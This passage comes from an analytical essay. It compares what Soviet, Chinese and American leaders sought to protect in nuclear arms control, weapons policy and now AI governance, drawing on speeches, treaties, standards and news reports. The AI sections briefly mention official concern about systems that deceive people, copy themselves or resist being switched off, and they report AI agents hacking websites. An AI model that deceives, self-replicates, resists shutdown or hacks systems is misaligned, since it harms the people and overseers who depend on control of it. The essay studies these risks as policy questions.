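Party leaders gave the same reasons in closed meetings as in the formal decree, which is fairly strong evidence that they punished Malenkov's words to protect the party's system of rule. Khrushchev's ambition probably explains the timing. But the case does not show that any of them would have accepted the end of civilization to keep power. They seem to have recognised the danger, or begun to, even though they forbade Malenkov to speak of it.

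### What Mao said about half of mankind

By the early 1960s the Chinese Communist Party was defending something close to the doctrine Moscow had dropped. Western writers often treat the party's leader, Mao Zedong, as the clearest example of a ruler who did not mind if much of humanity died. They rely mainly on a speech he gave in Moscow on 18 November 1957, which survives in two versions.

In *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*, Mao (1957) guesses that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people. He calls this very frightening, but then says it "would not be that bad" if half died. He argues that the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would recover within a century. The source is an interpreter's Russian text from a Moscow archive, which a historian later translated into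 English.

*Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* (Mao, 1957) is the version Mao edited himself. In it, he says half of mankind would die only "if the worst came to the worst", and adds that China desires peace because it has not finished building its economy. He may have softened his words afterwards. But the interpreter also made mistakes, such as putting British steel production at 2 million tons where the edited text has 20 million, so the harshest phrase may not be exactly what Mao said. In both versions, the imperialists start the war, and Mao wants fifteen years of peace first.

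Other quotations attributed to Mao need more care. Khrushchev's memoirs have Mao telling the conference that China might lose 300 million people, but neither version of this passage contains a figure for Chinese deaths. "The atomic bomb is a paper tiger" is a genuine quotation from a 1946 interview, and the Chinese Government's *The Atomic Bomb* (1964) credits Mao with it. In the edited speech he explained that one should despise an enemy in overall strategy but take him seriously in each battle, which does not imply that the weapon is harmless. The notorious promise of a civilization "a thousand times higher" on the ruins of imperialism comes from *Long Live Leninism!*, a collection that the Chinese party published in 1960, so it is evidence of the party's line but not of Mao's own words.

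Mao was apparently willing to discuss the deaths of more than a billion people as a loss that world socialism could survive. His concern is hard to classify as human, national or regime survival, because it was for a worldwide revolution rather than for China or his own hold on power. He also thought the species would survive. He recalled arguing the point with the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, who was more pessimistic. In the edited text, an unnamed foreign statesman says that everyone would die.

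So Mao did not say he would accept human extinction. He was also speaking for a country that, as he put it, had hand grenades but no atomic bombs, which gave him an obvious reason to sound unafraid. The speech is therefore weak evidence of what he would have risked in a crisis.

### Whether the bomb respects class

The two parties argued about this openly in 1963. On 14 July, the day before American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks in Moscow on limiting nuclear tests, the CPSU Central Committee (1963) published a long open letter to Soviet communists in *Pravda*. The Committee wrote that the atomic bomb "does not draw class distinctions" and would kill millions of workers for every capitalist. It asked who would build the beautiful future if exploiters and exploited both lay under the ruins.

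Eight years earlier the same committee had condemned Malenkov for saying things that would make people passive. It now rejected the Chinese claim that the truth about nuclear war would paralyse the masses, and held that the truth would mobilise them for peace. But the committee still predicted in the letter that the peoples of the world would sweep away capitalism if the imperialists started a war.

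People's Daily and Red Flag (1963), the Chinese party's newspaper and theoretical journal, answered this part of the letter on 19 November by attacking the idea of a shared human interest. In reply to Soviet praise for President John F. Kennedy's reasonableness in the Cuban missile crisis, they wrote that in a class society "there is no reason that can transcend class". In their view, Khrushchev had replaced all the world's real conflicts with an invented choice between common survival and total destruction. They compared him to Karl Kautsky, a German-speaking Marxist who had warned that the next war would end civilization.

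They were angriest that *Pravda*, as they quoted it, had asked what use principles are to someone whose head has been cut off. They replied that, by that logic, every revolutionary and every soldier who died fighting fascism had been a fool. Sidney Hook, who hated communism, had answered Bertrand Russell in much the same way.

People's Daily and Red Flag also denied that China wanted a nuclear war. They held that a socialist country must never use nuclear weapons first or use them to support revolutions abroad, and that giving in to threats would only lead to more threats. Much of the dispute was therefore about how to prevent a war, and someone who cared only about human survival could have taken either side.

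Soviet leaders by then had strong private reasons to fear nuclear war, which makes their appeal to common survival more credible. But they were also competing with China to lead world communism, and they wanted better relations with Washington. In the open letter, they claimed that keeping the peace was the best way to strengthen the socialist system. Polemics written to win over other communists can show what each party thought it could defend in public, but they are much weaker evidence of what either would have sacrificed.

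### A treaty that cost its authors little

On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Tests in the atmosphere scattered strontium-90, caesium-137 and other radioactive substances around the world. The Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963) cites scientists who estimated that every new series of tests endangered the health and lives of hundreds of thousands of people. More than 90 states had signed the treaty by September.

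The treaty did not stop its parties from testing underground, building weapons, adding to their stockpiles or using them in war. An August 1963 news report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, quotes the Soviet government reassuring its critics that it could still do all these things.

Underground tests stayed legal because the two sides could not agree on inspections, as a delegate told a United Nations committee in October 1963 (United Nations, *First Committee, 1323rd Meeting*, 1963). Instruments outside a country could detect a large explosion in the air, but they could not always distinguish a small underground one from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev had offered two or three visits a year, but Kennedy's negotiators wanted at least seven. Soviet officials regarded inspection as a cover for spying.

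The treaty is therefore weak evidence of whether the three governments put human, national or regime survival first. It protected people everywhere from fallout, though fallout from tests was never likely to end the species. It also hindered other countries from developing bombs, which suited all three governments. It let in no foreign inspectors and threatened no ruler's position. Kennedy still had to win over his generals, which he did partly by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests.

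Soviet resistance to inspectors fits a concern for national survival and a concern for regime survival equally well, because secrecy hid military weaknesses from the Americans and much else from Soviet citizens. Nobody has found a way to measure how much each reason mattered.

China refused to sign the treaty. It called for a world conference to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* reports that soon after the signing, the Chinese ambassador in Warsaw told his American counterpart that the treaty helped the nuclear powers consolidate their monopoly and left the United States free to make and use weapons, while denying others the means to protect themselves. China also accused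 Khrushchev of refusing in 1959 to give it a sample bomb.

The Chinese foreign minister, Chen Yi, told Japanese reporters in October 1963 that China must have modern weapons even if it had to "go without trousers", according to Papers Past's *Bomb for China*. A year later China exploded its first bomb, and the Chinese Government (1964) called self-defence the inalienable right of every sovereign state. China was poor, paid heavily for these weapons and said openly that it wanted them for protection against the United States, so the evidence that national survival was the motive is better than in most cases. But the bomb also brought Mao's party prestige at home, and Chinese leaders saw no conflict between protecting the country and raising the party's standing.

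### Aiming at what leaders value

On 25 July 1980, US President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, a secret nuclear strategy that depended on a judgment about what Soviet rulers wanted to see survive. It required military planners to prepare attacks on Soviet nuclear and conventional forces, on military and political leaders and their means of control, and on war industry.

The reasoning began with deterrence, which works by threatening something the other side values. In the 1960s, American officials had measured their power to deter mainly by the share of the Soviet population and industry they could destroy. Some of Carter's advisers doubted this was enough. Stalin's government had killed millions of its own citizens, and his successors were building deep bunkers for the leadership. If Soviet leaders thought they and the party's control could survive a war, the threat of ordinary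 people dying might not deter them from starting one. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said publicly that the United States had to threaten what Soviet leaders themselves valued most, including political and military control.

The strategy could give a leader a reason to fire first. If he believed that missiles were about to destroy him and his government, he would have little left to lose, like a leader who prolongs a losing war. An attack that killed the leadership might also leave nobody able to order a ceasefire, so planners wanted the option of sparing leaders at the start of a war.

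PD-59 is good evidence of what American officials assumed, but it does not establish that they were right. Soviet bunkers are weak evidence that they were, because elected leaders had bunkers too. The US government had hidden one for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia, and less than a month before PD-59, Carter signed PD-58, a directive on keeping the government running through a nuclear war. Few people would conclude from this that Carter cared more about his office than about Americans. Whatever a government wants to protect, its threat to retaliate is credible only if its commanders can survive an attack.

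The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to allow retaliation even if a first strike killed the leaders in Moscow. This suggests that Soviet leaders took the American threat seriously, but it doesn't show whether they feared most for themselves, their party or their country.

### Gorbachev's new thinking

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, called his foreign policy "new thinking". Its central claim was that values common to all humanity, above all survival, came before the interests of any class. He said this openly, although a similar claim had helped to ruin Malenkov. His colleague Yegor Ligachev objected in August 1988 that international relations still had a class character. This time the old doctrine lost, and Gorbachev soon moved Ligachev from overseeing ideology to overseeing agriculture.

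Large arms reductions followed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side let the other's inspectors watch. Khrushchev had resisted such inspections. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would unilaterally cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops. The START treaty of July 1991 limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules.

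Some historians take Gorbachev at his word and stress the influence of reformist advisers and of Soviet scientists who had spent years discussing nuclear war with Western colleagues. The American political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth give more weight to economic decline. The Soviet economy had almost stopped growing and the armed forces consumed a very large share of it, so the government needed to cut spending whatever its leaders believed about human survival. Others credit Ronald Reagan's military build-up, which threatened to make the competition even more expensive.

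Fear for the Soviet leadership's survival may also have played a part. American Pershing II missiles, deployed in West Germany from 1983, could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, and Soviet commanders worried that they could reach the command posts around Moscow. The 1987 treaty removed these missiles, so a Soviet leader who cared only about his own survival would have had a strong reason to sign it.

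The economic crisis explains why Gorbachev wanted arms cuts better than it explains the terms he accepted. He could have reduced spending without admitting inspectors or agreeing to unequal reductions. But the ideas alone do not explain the timing, since the danger of nuclear war was not new in 1985. The explanations are compatible, and the crisis probably gave people who already held these beliefs a chance to act on them.

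Gorbachev's conduct after 1988 is more telling. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, and in 1990 the Soviet party gave up its constitutional monopoly on power. A ruler who put party control first would probably have used force much earlier and more widely, as China's leaders did in Beijing in June 1989. Soviet troops killed protesters in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius, but Gorbachev never attempted a general crackdown, and he left office when the country dissolved in December 1991.

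It is fairly certain that Gorbachev gave human survival more weight than party doctrine had allowed. It is much less certain that he knowingly gave up his regime for it. He had expected his reforms to renew Soviet socialism, so he may have lost power by mistake.

### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

Early on 26 April 1986, just over a year after Gorbachev took office, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The authorities waited about 36 hours before evacuating Pripyat, the town next to the plant, and told the public almost nothing. On 28 April, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away detected the fallout, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation. That evening, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences. On 1 May, crowds marched through Kyiv in the usual parade, although radiation there had risen. Gorbachev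 did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May.

Confusion caused some of the delay, because plant managers at first reported that the reactor was intact and officials in Moscow believed them. But confusion does not explain why the parade went ahead or why the government classified medical information about the accident. Officials seem to have feared panic and embarrassment, and they had a long habit of hiding failures. That habit had helped cause the disaster, because the authorities had kept an earlier accident at a reactor near Leningrad secret from people who operated the same design.

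The evidence supports treating regime survival as one object of agreement, but it does not show a deliberate choice of the party over the people. An official who lies to protect his career may not be thinking about the party. Elected governments have also concealed nuclear accidents. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in northern England in 1957, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the full official report, partly because he feared it would endanger nuclear cooperation with the United States. But the public learned of the fire within days, and the authorities stopped the sale of milk from nearby farms.

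Chernobyl also led quickly to an agreement. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and the Soviet Union signed it the same day. A state that has an accident must promptly tell the countries that may be affected what happened, where and when, directly or through the agency. The duty applies when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for safety in another country. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

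The convention helps people in neighbouring countries, who may have time to take shelter or keep children from drinking contaminated milk, but it does not oblige a government to tell its own citizens anything. The people of Pripyat, who were in the greatest danger, would have had no claim under it. Moscow gave up little by agreeing, since the Swedes had shown that foreigners would detect a large release anyway, and it had much to gain from looking responsible after the humiliation of Chernobyl.

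Before Chernobyl, nuclear states shared a fear of accidents but had shown little interest in a binding duty of this kind. Perhaps they needed an accident that nobody could hide. An AI failure that left no trace abroad would not put the same pressure on states to agree to an incident channel.

### Weapons against the people at home

The convention did not cover how a government treats its own citizens. Gregory Koblentz, an American specialist in biological weapons, described a harsher version of this problem in his 2013 article *Regime Security*. He argued that some governments want chemical and biological weapons for use against rebels, dissidents and rivals at home, as well as against the foreign enemies cited in most explanations. He examined Iraq under Saddam Hussein and South Africa under apartheid.

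South Africa's secret programme, Project Coast, began in 1981. Its officers said they feared chemical attack by Soviet-backed forces in Angola, and they did develop protective equipment. But its scientists also worked on chemicals for controlling crowds and made poisons, which would have been of little use against an army in the field, for assassinating opponents of white rule.

Iraq built most of its chemical arsenal for its war with Iran in the 1980s, so national defence explains much of it. But in March 1988 Iraqi aircraft also attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed several thousand people, most of them civilians. Three years later an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, and Saddam did not use chemical weapons against it, probably because he feared retaliation that could destroy him. Within weeks, rebels rose against him in southern Iraq.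 They could not retaliate in kind, and American investigators later concluded that his forces dropped bombs filled with the nerve agent sarin on them.

The inference that rulers were seeking regime survival is stronger here than in any of the nuclear cases, because the targets were people inside the country who threatened the government. It does not extend to every chemical or biological programme. The huge Soviet biological programme, for example, was mainly for war against foreign states.

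A pact that relieves a government's fear of its neighbours may not remove its main reason for keeping a weapon. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its air force had used sarin again in 2017, in the civil war against its own population.

The convention, which democracies helped to write, bans poison gas everywhere. It also bans soldiers from using tear gas as a method of warfare against a foreign enemy, but allows police to use it against their own country's citizens.

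## What the Chinese and American governments say they fear from AI

Historians can compare what Soviet leaders said about nuclear war in public with the minutes of their closed meetings. Nobody outside the Chinese and American governments has such minutes for AI, so outsiders mostly rely on official documents, speeches and interviews. Officials in Beijing and Washington differ over what the danger is and who or what it would harm. Different parts of each government also disagree, and sometimes the same official gives two different answers.

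### Political security and public safety

On 30 May 2023 Xi chaired a meeting of the National Security Commission, the party body that oversees his comprehensive national security concept. According to the official summary, its members called on officials, in a single sentence, both to safeguard political security and to improve how they govern the security of internet data and AI. They set no rules for developers and did not say which AI risks they meant.

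In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, and six other agencies ordered chatbot providers to uphold "core socialist values" and block content inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. According to *Why China's government worries about AI* (2026), since ChatGPT's release officials had concentrated on the risk that chatbots might say unflattering things about China's leaders. When Xi Jinping said in 2017 that AI must always be "controllable", he meant that China should produce it at home under the government's authority.

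In its five-yearly decision on economic and social policy in July 2024, the party's Central Committee called for officials to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause appears in a section on national security, among measures on disaster relief, food and drug safety and the control of biological hazards. The Committee dealt with AI-generated content in another section. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, concludes from this placement that the Committee had large threats to public safety in mind rather than embarrassing chatbots, although the word *anquan* can refer to either.

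The decision seems intended to protect the Chinese population, but it does not specify from which dangers. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A later article in People's Daily was closer to the concerns of Western researchers. It called for work on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. Sheehan calls the picture mixed. The Committee left the design of the oversight system to others, so it required nothing of any company.

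Officials were more specific in September 2025, when a technical committee under the Cyberspace Administration published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework divides the dangers into flaws in the technology itself, risks from its use, and wider effects on society. They include false information, job losses, help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that might escape human control. One of the framework's principles is to prevent a loss of control that would threaten human survival, which is among the clearest statements by a Chinese official body that AI could endanger the whole species.

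The framework suggests grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. It does not specify whether an answer that undermines the party is worse than one that helps somebody make a nerve agent. The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it does not break the law.

### An ideological test for chatbots

The government has been much stricter about political content. Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing sees AI as crucial to the country's economic and military future but fears that chatbots could lead people to question party rule. The rules that Beijing formalised in November 2025 show how it deals with this fear. They rest on a national standard that companies are formally free to ignore, though regulators expect them to meet it before they offer a chatbot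 to the public. The standard tells companies to check both the data on which they train a model and the answers it gives:

| What the company checks | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, sampled by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | A bank of 2,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | A bank of 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
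| Questions the chatbot should answer | A bank of 500 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The last row matters because it includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. A company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question, so it has to train the chatbot to give acceptable answers.

The standard lists 31 risks. The first is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and the theft of trade secrets. An earlier version, from February 2024, also advised companies to watch for systems that might deceive people or copy themselves, but it set no pass mark for this.

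A Chinese company therefore risks little by neglecting loss of control but may be unable to launch a chatbot that fails the political test. This is the best evidence in the Chinese rules that, in practice, officials rank threats to party rule above catastrophic risk. It is not conclusive, because a government that feared both dangers equally might still have regulated speech first. Chatbots are already on people's phones, and their political answers are much easier to test than loss of control. An inspector can ask a chatbot about the killings in Beijing in 1989 and read the reply, but nobody has a reliable test of whether a future system will resist being switched off.

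### Lost jobs and stranded passengers

The party also has reason to fear what people will do if AI takes their work. In surveys by a state think tank, the share of Chinese workers who worried that AI might replace them rose from 49% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to *Why China's government worries about AI*. About 16% of young people were unemployed. Taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the government to slow the introduction of driverless taxis.

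In December 2025, Beijing's government published a ruling that companies could not dismiss employees because AI had replaced them. A commentary in state media accused companies that did so of "offloading" the risks of new technology onto workers. In late March 2026, more than a hundred driverless taxis in Wuhan suddenly stopped, some on highways, stranding passengers for up to two hours. Senior officials, including some from the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, soon met to discuss such incidents.

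It is hard to tell what officials are trying to protect in these cases. A ban on dismissals helps the workers who keep their jobs, and it also keeps angry people off the streets. Sheehan told the magazine that outsiders can't easily tell whether the elite worries about the technology itself or about the public's anxiety. Officials in any country would investigate if a hundred cars stopped on highways, so the police ministry's involvement proves little.

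American politicians face a similar problem, though voters can punish them more directly. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that state legislators are proposing restrictions on data centres at a record pace because residents object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. Trump has warned that limiting data centres would help China win. He apparently wants to protect the country's position, while a legislator who restricts a data centre may want to protect residents' water or win their votes.

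### How loss of control entered Chinese speeches

Chinese leaders spoke more openly about losing control of AI in 2026. *Why China's government worries about AI* reports that in a speech early that year Xi raised, "perhaps for the first time", a potential technical loss of control over the most advanced AI systems. The article doesn't name the speech or quote the remark, so it is weak evidence of what Xi meant.

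The record is clearer for Li Qiang, the premier and second-ranking leader. ARY News' *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026) reports that in June he warned a conference of business leaders and officials in Dalian of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses". He said the consequences could be serious if governance did not keep up. On 8 July, Xi told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from thinking AI might go wrong to thinking it is going wrong, but that is a lot to infer from one phrase in an otherwise upbeat speech.

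Nine days later, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) told an international audience in Shanghai that he wanted laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain "always under human control". He also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", a division similar to the one in the 2025 framework, so the technical committee's work may have reached his speechwriters.

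In the next sentence, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He presumably meant American restrictions on sales of advanced chips, although his own concept of national security is broader than almost any other government's. Most of the speech was about growth, open-source software and help for poorer countries. Xi used the word "humanity" often, but a ruler who wanted to protect only China, or only the party, could have given the same speech.

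### Scientists with access to the party

Some leading Chinese computer scientists have explicitly warned of human extinction. Wen Gao, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a 2021 paper about a machine that could repeatedly improve itself until it far surpassed people. He and his colleagues thought the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that named human extinction as a possible outcome. Xue Lan, a scholar who advises the Chinese government, also signed it. The signatories asked large companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

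These scientists have better access to power than most of their American colleagues. Sheehan explains that academics fill the government's advisory bodies in China, whereas company executives often dominate the debate in the United States. Gao has led a study session for the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so leaders. But the scientists do not all agree on how urgent the risk is. In July 2024 Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility, while Yao argued for moving research towards safety at once.

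The best evidence of the scientists' influence is a phrase that Xi uses. In September 2021 an expert committee that Xue chaired at the Ministry of Science and Technology called in its ethical norms for AI to be "always under human control". Xi adopted nearly the same words in October 2023 in his Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles, and used them again in Shanghai in 2026. The scientists evidently supplied some of his vocabulary, but he may not mean what they meant, because a party leader can take "human control" to mean control by the party.

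In February 2025 several of these experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. They describe it as China's counterpart to the government institutes that test AI models in Britain and the United States. The Carnegie study *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), based on dozens of interviews, found that it works quite differently. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and research bodies, and its main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, but its members do, and their tests range from whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals to whether it harms China's image.

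The association's leaders include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. Singer and colleagues think many of its experts sincerely worry about catastrophe. They take a speech by Xi, probably his April 2025 address to the Politburo, as a sign that the association may be influencing the leadership. But they also think the government backs the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Sheehan makes a similar point about the declaration on AI risks that China signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, since Chinese officials had often complained that other countries might exclude them from making the rules.

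The association's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order. One of its members, a research centre under the industry ministry, has little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent industry and balance the safety researchers.

The leadership's main goals are stronger evidence against the scientists' influence. In the same April 2025 session on AI, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", according to Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025). The American think tank argues that human-level AI has become an explicit goal of Chinese policy, and that when officials call for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI they mean systems that serve the party's internal security and its political and military plans. CNAS gave the goal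 less weight. They disagree partly because the Chinese term that Jamestown translates as "artificial general intelligence" can also refer to general-purpose models such as today's chatbots.

Advisers often repeat an old party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. One government adviser in Beijing told the magazine that the party would put its technological goals above everything else if it had to choose, and that it saw winning the AI race as "life or death". The adviser did not say whether the life at stake was the nation's or the party's. It would be the nation's if the party's leaders think a backward China would be at America's mercy, and the party's if they think a stagnant economy would turn the public against them.

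### Dialogues between experts

Yao, Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University began the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists signed a statement on red lines that developers of advanced AI should not cross. The head of Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, also signed it.

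The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from Zhang's institute, describes a joint statement about AI-assisted cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. The signatories warned that people who have limited technical skills and don't work for any government might within a year acquire some of the cyberattack methods that states use, which would pose unprecedented risks to infrastructure and national security.

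In 2023, Yao and his co-authors warned of human extinction, but the signatories in London spoke of national security. Perhaps they thought these attacks were more imminent, or had learned which concerns governments listen to. A month later, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that the two governments would draw up a protocol to keep non-state "bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The timing does not show that the scientists persuaded anyone, because officials could have recognized on their own that criminals and terrorists with such tools would threaten every government.

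### What Washington fears losing

American officials usually name China as the main danger. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", which sets out more than 90 measures and describes the United States as being in a race for "global dominance" in AI. In June 2026 Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away.

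The plan does address catastrophic risks. It calls for government experts to test whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would also require every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The plan acknowledges that people poorly understand how the most advanced systems work, and it proposes research on controlling them. But it presents this lack of understanding mostly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and it does not name human extinction as a danger.

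A country can lose first place and survive. Britain lost its industrial lead to the United States in the late nineteenth century and its naval lead in the first half of the twentieth. It remained an independent state, though it helped that the new leader was friendly. The fear Trump expressed in a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2026 was of losing first place. He said he did not "mind guardrails" but opposed rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Financial Express' *China has no guardrails* quotes him as saying that this would be "an unbelievable disadvantage".

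Bessent made a more extreme claim in September, that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, which makes American primacy a condition of national survival. This would be true if the winner could disarm everyone else, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects, but the administration's conduct does not fit the claim well. VOA reports that Washington has licensed some sales to China of the H200, an advanced processor made by the American company Nvidia. A government that believed the country would end if China pulled ahead would be reluctant to sell it the equipment. Officials could answer, perhaps rightly, that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but that argument treats AI as a competition in which the United States could survive a mistake.

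In the same interview, Trump said that China had "no guardrails". If guardrails include limits on what chatbots say, China has more of them than the United States. His claim was closer to the truth on catastrophic risk, because much of China's policy there is advisory.

The American texts discuss the constitutional order mainly in terms of free speech. The Action Plan says that AI systems should respect free expression and that the government should buy only from developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias". It also calls on officials to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity programmes from federal guidance on AI risk. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order on "woke AI" in government. A supporter would call these steps a defence of the Constitution, while a critic would see an administration using its purchasing power to make chatbots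 agree with it, and both could be partly right.

This is also a political test for AI by the standard applied to China. It is much narrower, because it governs only what federal agencies buy, and an American company may still offer the public a chatbot that ridicules the president. The White House also wanted officials to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, so both governments worry about political ideas reaching people through AI.

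Trump seems most concerned with his own standing when he talks about people who warn of danger from AI. In Ireland on 13 September 2026, a day after the head of the AI company Anthropic called on the industry to slow down, Trump blamed such warnings on "negative forces" that were raising "things that won't happen". *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) notes that he did not identify these forces, and that pioneers of the industry had raised the same concerns. The same month, he told a Los Angeles audience by telephone that the idea of robots taking over was a "hoax". He said critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who did not want it to succeed, and that these "could be political people, that could also be China".

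A leader who thinks that a warning serves his opponents can dismiss it without asking whether it is true. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, the American president said he was ready to work with them on safeguards, though he still described the risks as manageable. He may have softened his tone because he now needed their votes to pass laws, but reports of AI agents hacking into websites, including an Australian government portal, may also have changed his mind.

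Trump's objection to international rules seems to reflect a fear of losing economic growth as well as a wish for independence. On 19 November he told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle" the technology, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports. His objection to "globalist" regulation concerns who makes the rules, which a country that wants to govern itself can reasonably care about. But opposing "anything to control and stifle" AI would rule out strict American laws too, so independence cannot be his whole reason. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him in the same speech praising the "extraordinary prosperity" that AI was bringing.

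### Audiences and silences

Bessent made his "no day after tomorrow" remark at an event held by Breitbart, a right-wing news outlet. On 10 November he spoke in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes engagement between the two countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described a new dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other to serious incidents. He also spoke of knowing when "common purpose must prevail over competing interests".

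His statements are compatible, and he had connected them in May, when he said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all. On this view, the American lead leads China to negotiate, and the talks then protect both countries. The September remark alone would suggest that he cared only about winning. One could still conclude that he told each audience what it wanted to hear, but in New York he also warned an audience that favoured engagement against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

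Chinese leaders also vary their words by audience. In Shanghai, Xi spoke to foreigners mostly about humanity, while the National Security Commission put political security first. The internal text isn't necessarily more sincere than the speech, because officials who address a security body have their own reasons to sound alarmed about security. Still, the party stresses its hold on power more internally than in front of foreigners, so that emphasis probably isn't meant to impress foreigners.

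Silence is even harder to interpret. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting leaves out the pledge on military decisions, but this does not show that Xi rejected it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry also recorded Trump calling for cooperation on superintelligence on the same day that he attacked global regulation. Leaders may avoid discussing a danger because they don't believe it is real, because they don't want to frighten people, or because admitting it would weaken them in a negotiation. Soviet leaders punished Malenkov for talking about the end of civilization, but were soon saying similar things among themselves.

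People within each government also want different things. The Cyberspace Administration polices speech, the industry ministry wants growth, and Xue and Yao want safety, so a Chinese document may reflect a compromise among them rather than one set of fears. In Washington, the Action Plan proposed that DNA suppliers screen their customers, while the president called fears of a machine takeover a hoax. Even one person can have several aims. Xi probably wants people everywhere to live, China to be strong and the party to rule, and he has rarely had to choose among them in public.

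Giving up something valuable reveals more about a government's fears than another speech does, and China has done so on a small scale. In March 2026, hundreds of people queued outside the Shenzhen headquarters of the technology company Tencent to install OpenClaw, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a user's computer. It was free, popular and expected to raise productivity, which the government wanted. Some users lost sensitive data. Regulators then banned it from banks and other sensitive sectors, and the government asked experts to propose safety standards for agents. Officials gave up some of the benefits of a useful technology because they feared hackers, leaks of personal data and agents that might take over people's devices, but they had not yet had to give up a lead over the United States for the same reason.

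## Which AI risks states will agree to limit

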